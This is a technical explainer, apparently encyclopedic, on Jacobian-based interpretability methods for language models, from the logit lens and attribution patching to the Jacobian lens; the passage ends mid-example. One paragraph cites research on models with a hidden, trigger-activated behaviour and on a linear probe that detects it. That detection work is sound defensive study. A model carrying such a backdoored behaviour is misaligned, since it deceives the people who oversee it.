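# Jacobian-based methods for linking internal directions to output in large language models

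## What a derivative says about a model's internal directions

Jacobian-based methods identify which internal directions of a large language model affect the words it produces. A language model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers), transforms them in a fixed sequence of layers, and uses the last of them to predict the next piece of text. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the vectors in between, but the numbers are unlabeled, so it is hard to work out what they represent. Jacobian-based methods take the derivative of the model's late-stage numbers with respect to its intermediate ones. The resulting matrix, the Jacobian, links a direction in the middle of the model to particular words at the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known of these methods, the Jacobian lens,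 which averages such derivatives over many texts.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by present standards but has the usual layout. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The largest version has 48 layers and works with vectors of 1,600 numbers.

The model first looks up the incoming token's vector of 1,600 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one position.

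Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Its attention part gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. No other part of the model moves information between positions. Its MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network in its own right) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, passes each number through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 1,600 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps much like this:

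h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and concluded that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The 1,600 coordinates therefore have no special status, so researchers look for meaning in directions, which are vectors along which they can measure or change an activation.

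After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed matrix with one row of 1,600 numbers for each token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect the prediction.

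The final normalization looks like a nuisance for anyone who wants to differentiate, but Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that most of it folds into the unembedding matrix. The normalization divides the vector by a single number σ that measures its overall size. Everything else it does (multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant and, in some models, subtracting the mean and adding a fixed vector) is the same for every text, so one can apply it to the token's row in advance. Write y for the final activation before normalization and u for the adjusted row. Then

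logit = (u · y) / σ + constant

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. The constant can differ between tokens but does not depend on the text.

### From the Jacobian to a token's direction

Let h be the activation at a given layer and token position in a fixed text. The rest of the model's computation at that position is a function f that turns h into the final activation y, so y = f(h). The Jacobian J of f at h is the table of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of y changes when the j-th number of h changes slightly. For GPT-2 the table has 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns. A change to h also affects later token positions through attention, and the final activation at each of those has its own Jacobian with respect to h. Earlier positions do not change, because attention in these models draws only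 on the current position and the ones before it.

To get from the matrix to a word, take the adjusted unembedding row u of some token, say "elephant". The token's score before normalization is u · f(h), and by the chain rule the gradient of that score with respect to h is

g = Jᵀu

The vector g is the sum of the rows of J, each weighted by the matching number in u. Like u, it has 1,600 numbers, but it belongs to the intermediate layer rather than the last one. Adding a small vector d to h changes the score for "elephant" by about g · d. Of all small changes of equal length, the one in the direction of g raises the score most.

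That last statement depends on how one measures length. Doubling the scale of one coordinate of the stream and halving the weights that read it would leave the model's computation unchanged, but it would halve the derivative along that coordinate and change the direction of g. Murphy and Brostow note that, in general, such a change of coordinates preserves only the product g · d. A gradient measures changes, and using it as a direction to push along assumes the ordinary notion of distance. Murphy and Brostow also make a smaller approximation by holding σ fixed, which makes the change in the logit proportional to g · d. But a push alters σ too, so the exact derivative of the final logit includes a term for that change.

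Software computes these derivatives by reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which engineers call backpropagation when they use it to train networks. It runs the model forward once, storing the intermediate values, then starts from one chosen output number and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. A backward pass that starts from the i-th coordinate of y yields only the i-th row of J. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), the procedure takes at most about four times as much arithmetic as evaluating the function itself.

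A backward pass can also start from u · y, which gives g directly without the full matrix J. For one or two tokens, this takes less computation than finding J. For the whole vocabulary it would take 50,257 passes, so it is better to compute J in 1,600 passes and multiply the unembedding matrix by it, which gives every token's gradient at once. Those 1,600 passes also run through all the layers in between, so they give the corresponding rows of those layers' Jacobians too.

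### What the approximation leaves out

A derivative supports a prediction about what happens when h changes. For a change d,

f(h + d) = f(h) + Jd + r(d)

The first two terms on the right are the first-order approximation, and the remainder r(d) is the difference between the true output and that approximation. By the definition of a derivative, the remainder shrinks faster than d does. Where the function is smooth, it shrinks roughly with the square of d's length.

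The linear approximation given by a derivative can become much less accurate over larger steps. For example, suppose the output is the product of two numbers a and b, currently 2 and 1. The output is 2, and its derivatives are 1 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b. If both numbers increase by 0.1, the approximation gives 2.3 and the true value is 2.31. If both increase by 1, the approximation gives 5 and the true value is 6, so a step ten times as long produces an error a hundred times as large. Transformers contain many such products. In attention, for instance, information from a position is multiplied by a weight, and both depend on activations. The nonlinear functions in the MLPs and the divisions in the normalization steps add further nonlinearity.

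J describes the model near one activation, on one text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses this restriction, since calculus guarantees nothing about J away from the point where it was evaluated. Experimenters rarely make tiny changes, so they need to test how far the approximation holds. A common test is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation and letting the model continue. In their language-model experiments, Murphy and Brostow add a vector whose length equals the median activation length at that layer. For changes this large, the derivative can help choose a promising direction, but only running the altered model shows what that direction does.

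### Present, used, effective

Claims about directions often conflate three questions. Suppose a model reads an arithmetic problem written in French. The first question is whether someone could tell from the activation that the text is French. The second is whether the model uses that information to solve the problem. The third is whether changing the activation along some "French" direction would alter the output. These questions can have different answers. The language may be easy to recover and play no part in the arithmetic, while a large enough change along the direction still makes the answer wrong.

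Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a model's activations contain some piece of information. They collect activations from many texts, label each text for some property, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well on new texts, the activations contain the information, or at least something correlated with it. To check that the probe isn't succeeding merely because it is flexible, researchers can also train it on random labels and compare the accuracies. But this procedure doesn't involve the model's later layers, so the probe may detect leftovers from earlier processing that those layers don't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network itself never uses.

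A direction that carries information can be useful for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, whether or not the model computes with it. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In that work, a simple linear detector ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe detects requires intervening on the model. One approach is ablation, which removes the component of the activation h along the probe's direction w by replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, then lets the model continue. If performance on a task drops, something in the removed component was contributing, but the removal may also have taken out other information. If performance holds up, the model may still have used the information, because it may hold a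 second copy elsewhere or reach the answer by another route, as Barez and colleagues point out. Whether the model uses the information is the hardest of the three questions to settle, and it is particularly hard to show that it doesn't.

A derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. For example, suppose an MLP unit replaces negative inputs with zero and currently receives −1. Its output and derivative are both 0, so the first-order prediction is that changing the input does nothing, but raising the input by 3 makes the output 2. A direction with a zero derivative can therefore matter a great deal on other texts or after a larger change. Conversely, the output may be very sensitive to a direction along which the model's own activations hardly vary. Changing an activation along that direction can produce a striking result even though the model does not ordinarily carry information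 that way. To show that the model uses a direction, an experimenter would need to show both that the activation varies along it as the relevant content varies and that the output depends on this variation.

### Two earlier readouts

Before researchers averaged Jacobians, they had simpler ways of turning an intermediate activation into words. One is the logit lens, introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT* by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). It applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly to an activation from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. On GPT-2, early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, a fair guess at the next token typically formed somewhere in the middle, and later layers refined it. For instance, after the words "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million". The post calls the method partial, since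 activations may hold information that does not show up as scores over tokens.

As Gurnee and colleagues note, the logit lens amounts to assuming that the Jacobian is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. A layer maps h to h + F(h), where F(h) is what the layer adds to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is I + F′, where F′ is the derivative of F. For the effect at the token's own position, the Jacobian of all the remaining layers is the product of these factors. The logit lens keeps the I in each factor and drops the F′. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model, where few factors remain, and poor far from it. The architecture doesn't guarantee that it works at all, since, as nostalgebraist observes, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and carry out exactly the same computation, but the unembedding matrix would then have nothing intelligible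 to decode.

The tuned lens replaces the assumption with training. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that the logit lens failed on several model families. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens fits a matrix A and a vector b for each layer and decodes Ah + b in place of h, with A and b chosen so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicts the final output much better than the logit lens. But A is fitted to data and is not a derivative of anything the model computes, so Gurnee and colleagues call the training objective correlational. Belrose and colleagues also tested their lens by intervention. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small open model, they found the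 directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the directions that matter to the tuned lens mostly matter to the model too. However, the training rewards agreement with the final prediction, so a lens that decodes only the final answer scores well even where the activation also holds the steps leading up to it.

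## Derivatives taken on a single prompt

### Attribution patching

An early use of these derivatives was to estimate the results of activation patching with less computation. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy a single activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Nanda illustrates this in *Attribution Patching* with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", for which the right next word is "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right next word becomes "John". Researchers run the altered sentence, copy in one activation from the original, and measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". An activation that restores the preference for "Mary" by itself must carry the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

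Every copy needs its own run of the model, and there are many activations to try. A transformer's attention part consists of several heads, each with its own attention weights, and the largest GPT-2 has 1,200 of them in all. Testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one backward pass. Let a be an activation in the run on the altered sentence, a′ the corresponding activation in the run on the original, and m the difference in logits. Then

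estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where the gradient comes from the altered run. The method needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many activations there are. Nanda put the saving in this example at about 30,000-fold.

The formula is the first-order approximation g · d, where d is the difference between the model's activations on two prompts. It therefore covers both parts of the test for use, the variation in the activation and its effect on the output. But this difference can be large, which can make the approximation inaccurate. Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream. He recommended using the method to find candidates that researchers would then check by actual patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) supports this caution. It applied the method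 to connections between components and reports only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27).

Researchers still use attribution patching as a first screen, but they now have several ways to improve on it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which it overlooks important components and proposed a variant that fixes them. Another weakness is that a gradient taken at one end of the step ignores how the slope changes along the way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a remedy from Hanna and colleagues (2024), which computes the gradient at a series of blends between the two inputs and takes the average. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor series. Writing g for the gradient and δ for a′ − a, their estimate is

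g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of m. One further backward pass gives the product Hδ without the full matrix. For large steps, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several pieces and recompute both terms at the start of each. With five pieces, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The most recent improvement adds some real patching. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Other repairs replace the gradient with different propagation rules.

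### The detached Jacobian

Attribution patching compares two prompts, but one can also look for a linear map that turns a single prompt's input vectors into the model's output. The ordinary Jacobian is not such a map. For example, the MLPs of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 use Swish, a nonlinear function that multiplies a number x by sigmoid(x), a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. If one holds the sigmoid fixed at 0.88 and differentiates only the remaining x, the derivative is 0.88, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct output.

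Elhage and colleagues held attention weights fixed in small models without MLPs. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended this trick to whole language models. The extension works because every operation in many current transformers has the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Golden runs the model normally, then computes the derivatives with each A(x) held at its value from that run. Programmers call this detaching, hence the name "detached Jacobian".

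In the normalization steps, the factor to hold fixed is the number that divides the vector. In the MLPs of Llama 3, which multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx entry by entry (W and Z are weight matrices), it is Swish(Wx). In attention, it is the set of attention weights, while the vectors that those weights mix remain variable. What remains is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. Such a chain is linear, and a linear function with no constant term equals its own derivative times its input. The method therefore needs models whose layers don't add constant vectors. It produces one matrix J⁺ for each input token, and

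y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + J_k⁺x_k

where x₀ to x_k are the embeddings of the tokens and y is the model's final output vector.

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An error this small amounts to rounding error. Across the two versions, Golden also tested Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

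The algebra guarantees this accuracy for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that a trained model does anything simple. The detached map also does not predict what happens when the input changes. In the Swish example, raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts 0.109, and the detached one predicts 0.088. The error is worse for normalization. Doubling a vector before normalization leaves the result the same, and the ordinary Jacobian correctly gives no change, but the detached map predicts that the output doubles. The detached map also leaves out any effect that comes from changing where the heads attend.

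Golden states that the map holds only at the exact input, and the later version of the paper calls it "pointwise" linear, which is a better description than the original title's "locally linear". Golden adds that this restriction matters less at the input, where the only vectors that occur are the embeddings of actual tokens. That seems fair for reading a prompt, but the restriction matters a great deal for steering and ablation, which move intermediate activations to values that no token supplied.

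To find out what the matrices contain, Golden used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of separate channels:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ (the singular value), and writes the result along a direction u. The channels are ordered by strength. Golden decoded the output directions u with the unembedding matrix and matched the input directions v to the nearest token embeddings. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the leading output directions decoded to candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt.

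Golden applied the same analysis to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the sentence with "only", early layers gave unintelligible tokens. From about layer 25, the leading directions gave words such as "bridge", "exit" and "highway", and "only" became prominent in later layers. Across 100 short phrases, a single channel usually dominated the first token's matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and equals 1 when the matrix has only one channel. The stable rank averaged 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B.

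The strongest channels write likely next words, as expected, since the matrices have to add up to the model's output on that prompt. The words related to bridges and roads are more interesting, because the model did not go on to produce them. Golden also tested steering by computing a matrix at an intermediate layer from "The Golden Gate", applying it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixing the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, while Llama 3.1 8B put a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models, and they apply the matrix to a different input from the one at which it is exact.

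The ordinary Jacobian of a single prompt also has singular vectors, and these do describe the effects of small changes to the activation. The first input singular vector is the direction in which a small push to the activation moves the output furthest. The blog post *an exploration of the j lens* treats these vectors as a ready-made set of steering directions for each layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* computes 768 such Jacobians in each of four models, from the middle layer to the last, and fits power laws to their singular values. A power law implies that the singular values decline gradually, with no sharp cut-off after the first few.

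### Jacobian Scopes

A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per row. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, need only one pass in total, because they choose in advance which feature of the output to explain. Their aim is to find the input tokens that most affect a prediction. Let y be the final activation after normalization, J_t its Jacobian with respect to the embedding of input token t, and v a direction that captures the chosen feature. Then

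influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

The vector-Jacobian product vᵀJ_t is the gradient of v · y with respect to token t's embedding. Its length is the furthest y can move along v per unit of change in that embedding, for small changes. One backward pass from v · y computes this gradient for every input token.

Liu and colleagues call the method Semantic Scope when v is the unembedding row of a particular word. The score then measures influence on that word's logit. In one example, where Llama 3.2 1B was completing a description of a person's politics, the method traced "liberal" to the token "Columbia" in the prompt and "conservative" to "the South". In Temperature Scope, v is y scaled to length 1. The length of y multiplies all the logits, so this score shows which tokens make the model more or less confident.

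Fisher Scope covers the whole distribution over next tokens, which takes a little more mathematics. The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the starting point is zero and a first-order score would be zero for every token. To second order, a small change d in y produces a divergence of

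½ dᵀFd, with F = WᵀSW and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here W is the unembedding matrix, p is the list of token probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Fisher Scope sets v to the leading eigenvector of F, which is the direction in which a change to y alters the distribution most. Computing F requires only the model's current output, so the method still needs just one backward pass.

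Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one of English passages and one of German-to-English translation. In 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, the best Scope did significantly better than the best established gradient method. One comparison was inconclusive, and an older method, integrated gradients, did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

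The margins were often small. On the English passages with Llama 3.2 3B, Fisher Scope scored 1.17, the best older method 1.12 and random choice 0.23. The comparison also somewhat favours the Scopes, because it compared the best of three Scopes with the best of two older gradient methods. Surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope usually did as well as methods built around the correct word, even though they use no information about it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely words depend on the same tokens that shift the whole distribution.

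Because there is no second prompt, the scores measure only sensitivity. A token can score highly because of a change to its embedding that replacing one word with another would never produce. Some early tokens also score highly because many attention heads attend to them whatever they contain, a pattern known as an attention sink.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The matrix S is also central to an account of why a direction that represents a concept may fail to steer a model towards it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of a set of tokens. For refusal, the set might include "cannot" and "won't". Let r be a vector with a 1 for each token in the set and a 0 for every other token, so that the total is r · p. Let Z be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to an intermediate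 activation h. Adding a small vector v to h changes the logits by about Zv. Since S is the Jacobian of the softmax, the chain rule gives

change in r · p ≈ rᵀSZv

The row vector rᵀSZ plays the same part as the gradient g did for a single token's score, except that it accounts for the softmax as well. Multiplying out S shows that the right-hand side is a covariance. If one draws tokens at random with probabilities p, it is the covariance between belonging to the concept's set and the change in logit. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

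change in r · p ≈ σ(Zv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Zv)

Shafran and Geva call σ(Zv) the capacity, σ(r) the responsiveness, and the correlation the alignment. The capacity is large when the push moves the logits of likely tokens by different amounts, and zero when it moves them all equally, since an equal shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when q is one half, about 0.1 when q is 1%, and 0.01 when q is 0.01%. The alignment is positive when the logits that rise are mostly those of the concept's own tokens.

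The experiments covered 50 concepts and four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Capacity predicted the size of the output's response well. When Shafran and Geva pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, the KL divergence they predicted from the local derivative closely tracked the one they measured. The output was sensitive to few directions, with a median effective number ranging from 23 in Qwen to 47 in Llama, around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Directions found by subtracting the mean activation on neutral texts from the mean on texts about a concept had 90% more capacity than random ones, compared with 38% more for directions found by training linear probes.

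The current context limited which tokens steering could make more likely. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. Random directions gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the limit comes mainly from the context rather than the choice of direction.

Alignment varied even more with the text. Shafran and Geva computed each concept's locally best direction in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, a concept's directions were nearly perpendicular across texts, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction from one text, when tried in another, had less than 10% of the locally best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

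To see how the factors combine, they steered the models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that adding a concept's direction made the concept less likely. The responsiveness figure partly reflects the choice of measure. Raising a word's probability from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold increase, but it adds almost nothing to r · p. The alignment result is harder to attribute to the measure, since no choice of scale would turn a rise into a fall.

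Capacity and alignment can favor different positions. In one small example, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the experimenter adds a "green" direction at one position to make "green" more likely as the next word. Capacity is highest at the final position, but alignment is only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The first-order effect is therefore 3.2 times larger at the earlier word, seven positions back.

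Shafran and Geva also used the analysis to train probes. They averaged the matrix ZᵀSZ, which measures sensitivity in each direction, over texts for a concept, then restricted the probes to the 128 most sensitive directions. The increase in median steering score ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often performed only about as well as the simple difference of means, so the restriction corrects a weakness in probes more than it improves on existing steering methods.

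### General effect and local use

In Nanda's example, the two sentences differ only in the name after the comma, and changing that name from "Mary" to "John" raises the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John". To the extent that a first-order approximation holds there, the derivative at that position links a direction for "John" to the output "Mary". This link is useful for studying how the model handles this sentence, but it depends on the sentence, in which the bag goes to whoever does not already appear twice. In a story about a man called John, the same direction would more plausibly raise the logit of "John". The link found on this prompt would therefore mislead a researcher who wanted to label each direction with the word it generally tends to produce.

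Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many texts because, they write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a Jacobian from one prompt "conflates" the model's general disposition to verbalize a concept with the use of that concept in the current context. Averaging should cancel much of what is specific to each text. It favours input directions that write to nearly the same output direction every time and weakens those that write to many different ones, as *an exploration of the j lens* describes it in terms of singular vectors. Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that averaging may also lose much useful information: if the best directions for one concept have cosine similarities below 0.2 from text to text, the average will leave out much of what works in any single text.

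## The Jacobian lens, an average of derivatives over many texts

### Averaging within one relation

Averaging Jacobians over many texts loses less when the model uses the activation in the same way in every text. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) averaged over such texts in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, three years before the Jacobian lens appeared. They studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (the trumpet). To continue "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its activation for Miles Davis to the word "trumpet". They wanted to know whether a single linear map could approximate that step for any musician.

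Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the object. Around one particular subject s₀, the first-order approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

Here W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, and the constant b makes the approximation exact at s₀ itself. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for eight subjects of the same relation, each time listing the other seven as solved examples in the prompt, and averaged the results. Their map for the relation is

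F(s) ≈ βWs + b

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" multiplies the averaged Jacobian by β because the Jacobian alone underestimated how far the output moves. The paper connects this underestimate with the model's normalization steps, which discard the overall size of a vector. Each model has one value of β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments.

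From a dataset of more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that the model got right. They then checked whether the map's top token matched the model's on new subjects. For almost half the relations, it matched on more than 60% of subjects, but for some others the map hardly worked. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of its answers at any layer. Results tended to be worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

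Several simpler maps did worse on average, including the logit lens, a linear regression on the same eight examples, and a map that only adds a constant vector to s. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that both W and b are necessary. The comparisons show that W is necessary, but none of them uses W without b, the form that the Jacobian lens later took.

They also used the map in reverse, to edit the model's answers. If o is the final activation that leads to "trumpet" and o′ the one that leads to "guitar", the map predicts that the following change to the subject's activation will turn one answer into the other:

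Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest channels of W. Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated strongly with the accuracy of the map's predictions (R = 0.84), and for almost all relations the edits succeeded more often than the predictions. The comparison favours the edits somewhat, because they chose each relation's layer and number of channels to make the edits work best. The edits may also have succeeded more often because the constant b cancels out of o′ − o, so a wrong constant harms only the predictions.

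A map for one relation can also be used to read a fact from an activation. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens and tested it on prompts that steer the model toward a false answer. One such prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. On 11,891 of these prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. So the activation often encoded a fact that the model did not state, but the researcher had to choose the relation in advance to find it.

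### From one relation to all texts

The Jacobian lens doesn't require that decision. Gurnee and colleagues average over ordinary text of all kinds, and over many pairs of positions within each text. Let h_t be the activation at position t in some layer, and y_t′ the final activation at position t′, before normalization. The lens matrix for that layer is

J = E[∂y_t′ / ∂h_t]

where E stands for the average over prompts, over source positions t, and over target positions t′ that are the same as t or later. The prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to what models train on. The result is one square matrix per layer.

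To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J and then treats the product as if it were the model's final activation:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here norm is the final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, though researchers mostly look at the few most probable tokens. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a blog post about a replication on GPT-2, used this to test its code, and the two readouts were identical to the last digit.

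The rows of W_U J are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. If u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the fixed parts of the normalization as before, its J-lens vector is

v = Jᵀu

and its score, before division by the overall size of Jh, is v · h. This is the formula for the gradient g on a single prompt, with the average Jacobian in place of one prompt's Jacobian. Because multiplying by u and averaging can happen in either order, v is simply the average of the gradients g over all the texts and positions. At a given layer, it is the direction that on average most raises the score of "elephant", or whichever token u belongs to.

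This average measures effects on scores before normalization, whereas the effect of a push on the actual logits also depends on σ, the size of the final activation. A context with a large σ therefore counts for more in v than its effect on the logits justifies. The average also includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why this might help. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before it is clear whether they will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word, so derivatives of the next prediction alone may miss it, but it may well come up a few words later.

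### Summing over target positions

The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues provide computes J with backward passes. For each prompt, the program runs the model forward, adds up the first coordinate of the final activation over all positions, and runs a backward pass from the total. This gives, for every layer and every source position t, the first row of

Σ ∂y_t′ / ∂h_t

where the sum runs over all target positions t′. Those before t contribute nothing. The program averages the row over source positions and repeats the procedure for each of the other coordinates, which completes the matrix for that prompt. Last, it averages the matrices of all the prompts.

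The pseudocode sums the effects over target positions, whereas the formula averages them. The released code also sums over target positions, and then averages over source positions, according to its documentation, *jacobian-lens*.

If we read the formula's average as giving equal weight to every pair of positions, the pseudocode produces a larger matrix than the formula. A sequence of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs in which the target is not before the source, but the pseudocode divides the total over these pairs by T. Every entry of its matrix is therefore (T + 1)/2 times as large, or 64.5 times for 128 tokens. The normalization step in the readout cancels this factor, so the list of tokens stays the same. The J-lens vectors become longer but keep their directions, which matters only to someone who steers by adding a fixed multiple of a vector without first rescaling it.

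One could also read the formula as choosing a source position at random and then one of its available targets. A source near the end of the text has few targets, so under this reading its effect on its own position gets a large share of the weight. With 128 tokens, an effect ten positions later would count 46% as much as an effect at the same position, and one 64 positions later 13% as much. In the pseudocode, the corresponding figures are 92% and 50%. Summing therefore gives considerably more weight to long-range effects, and the resulting matrix can differ in direction as well as size. The formula in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* instead averages over distances from 1 up to a maximum, so it leaves out the effect at the activation's own position.

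Small discrepancies of this sort are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for an open model, reports four wrong attempts before matching a published lens, all of which gave plausible results. One mistake, recording the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it, produced a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one, close enough that the difference could be mistaken for noise. The corrected version reached 0.998. It leaves out the first four positions of each prompt and the last position, whose sum contains only the effect on itself.

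### The missing constant

Hernandez and colleagues kept both parts of the first-order approximation, the slope W and the constant b. The Jacobian lens keeps only the slope. Expanding the rest of the model around some typical activation h₀ gives

f(h) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h − h₀) = Jh + b, where b = f(h₀) − Jh₀

In this formula the Jacobian multiplies only the change h − h₀, whereas the lens multiplies it by the whole activation h and decodes the result, Jh. If the approximation held everywhere, Jh would be the difference between the output for h and the output for an activation of all zeros. A lens score is therefore a first-order prediction of how much a token's score would fall if the activation were set to zero, a change far too large for the approximation to be reliable.

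It follows that Jh is not an estimate of the final activation, even if the remaining layers are perfectly linear. An example in two dimensions shows what it does measure. Suppose that the Jacobians in two contexts are

J₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and J₂ = [[1, 3], [0, 1]]

where the inner brackets are the rows. Their average is

J = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]

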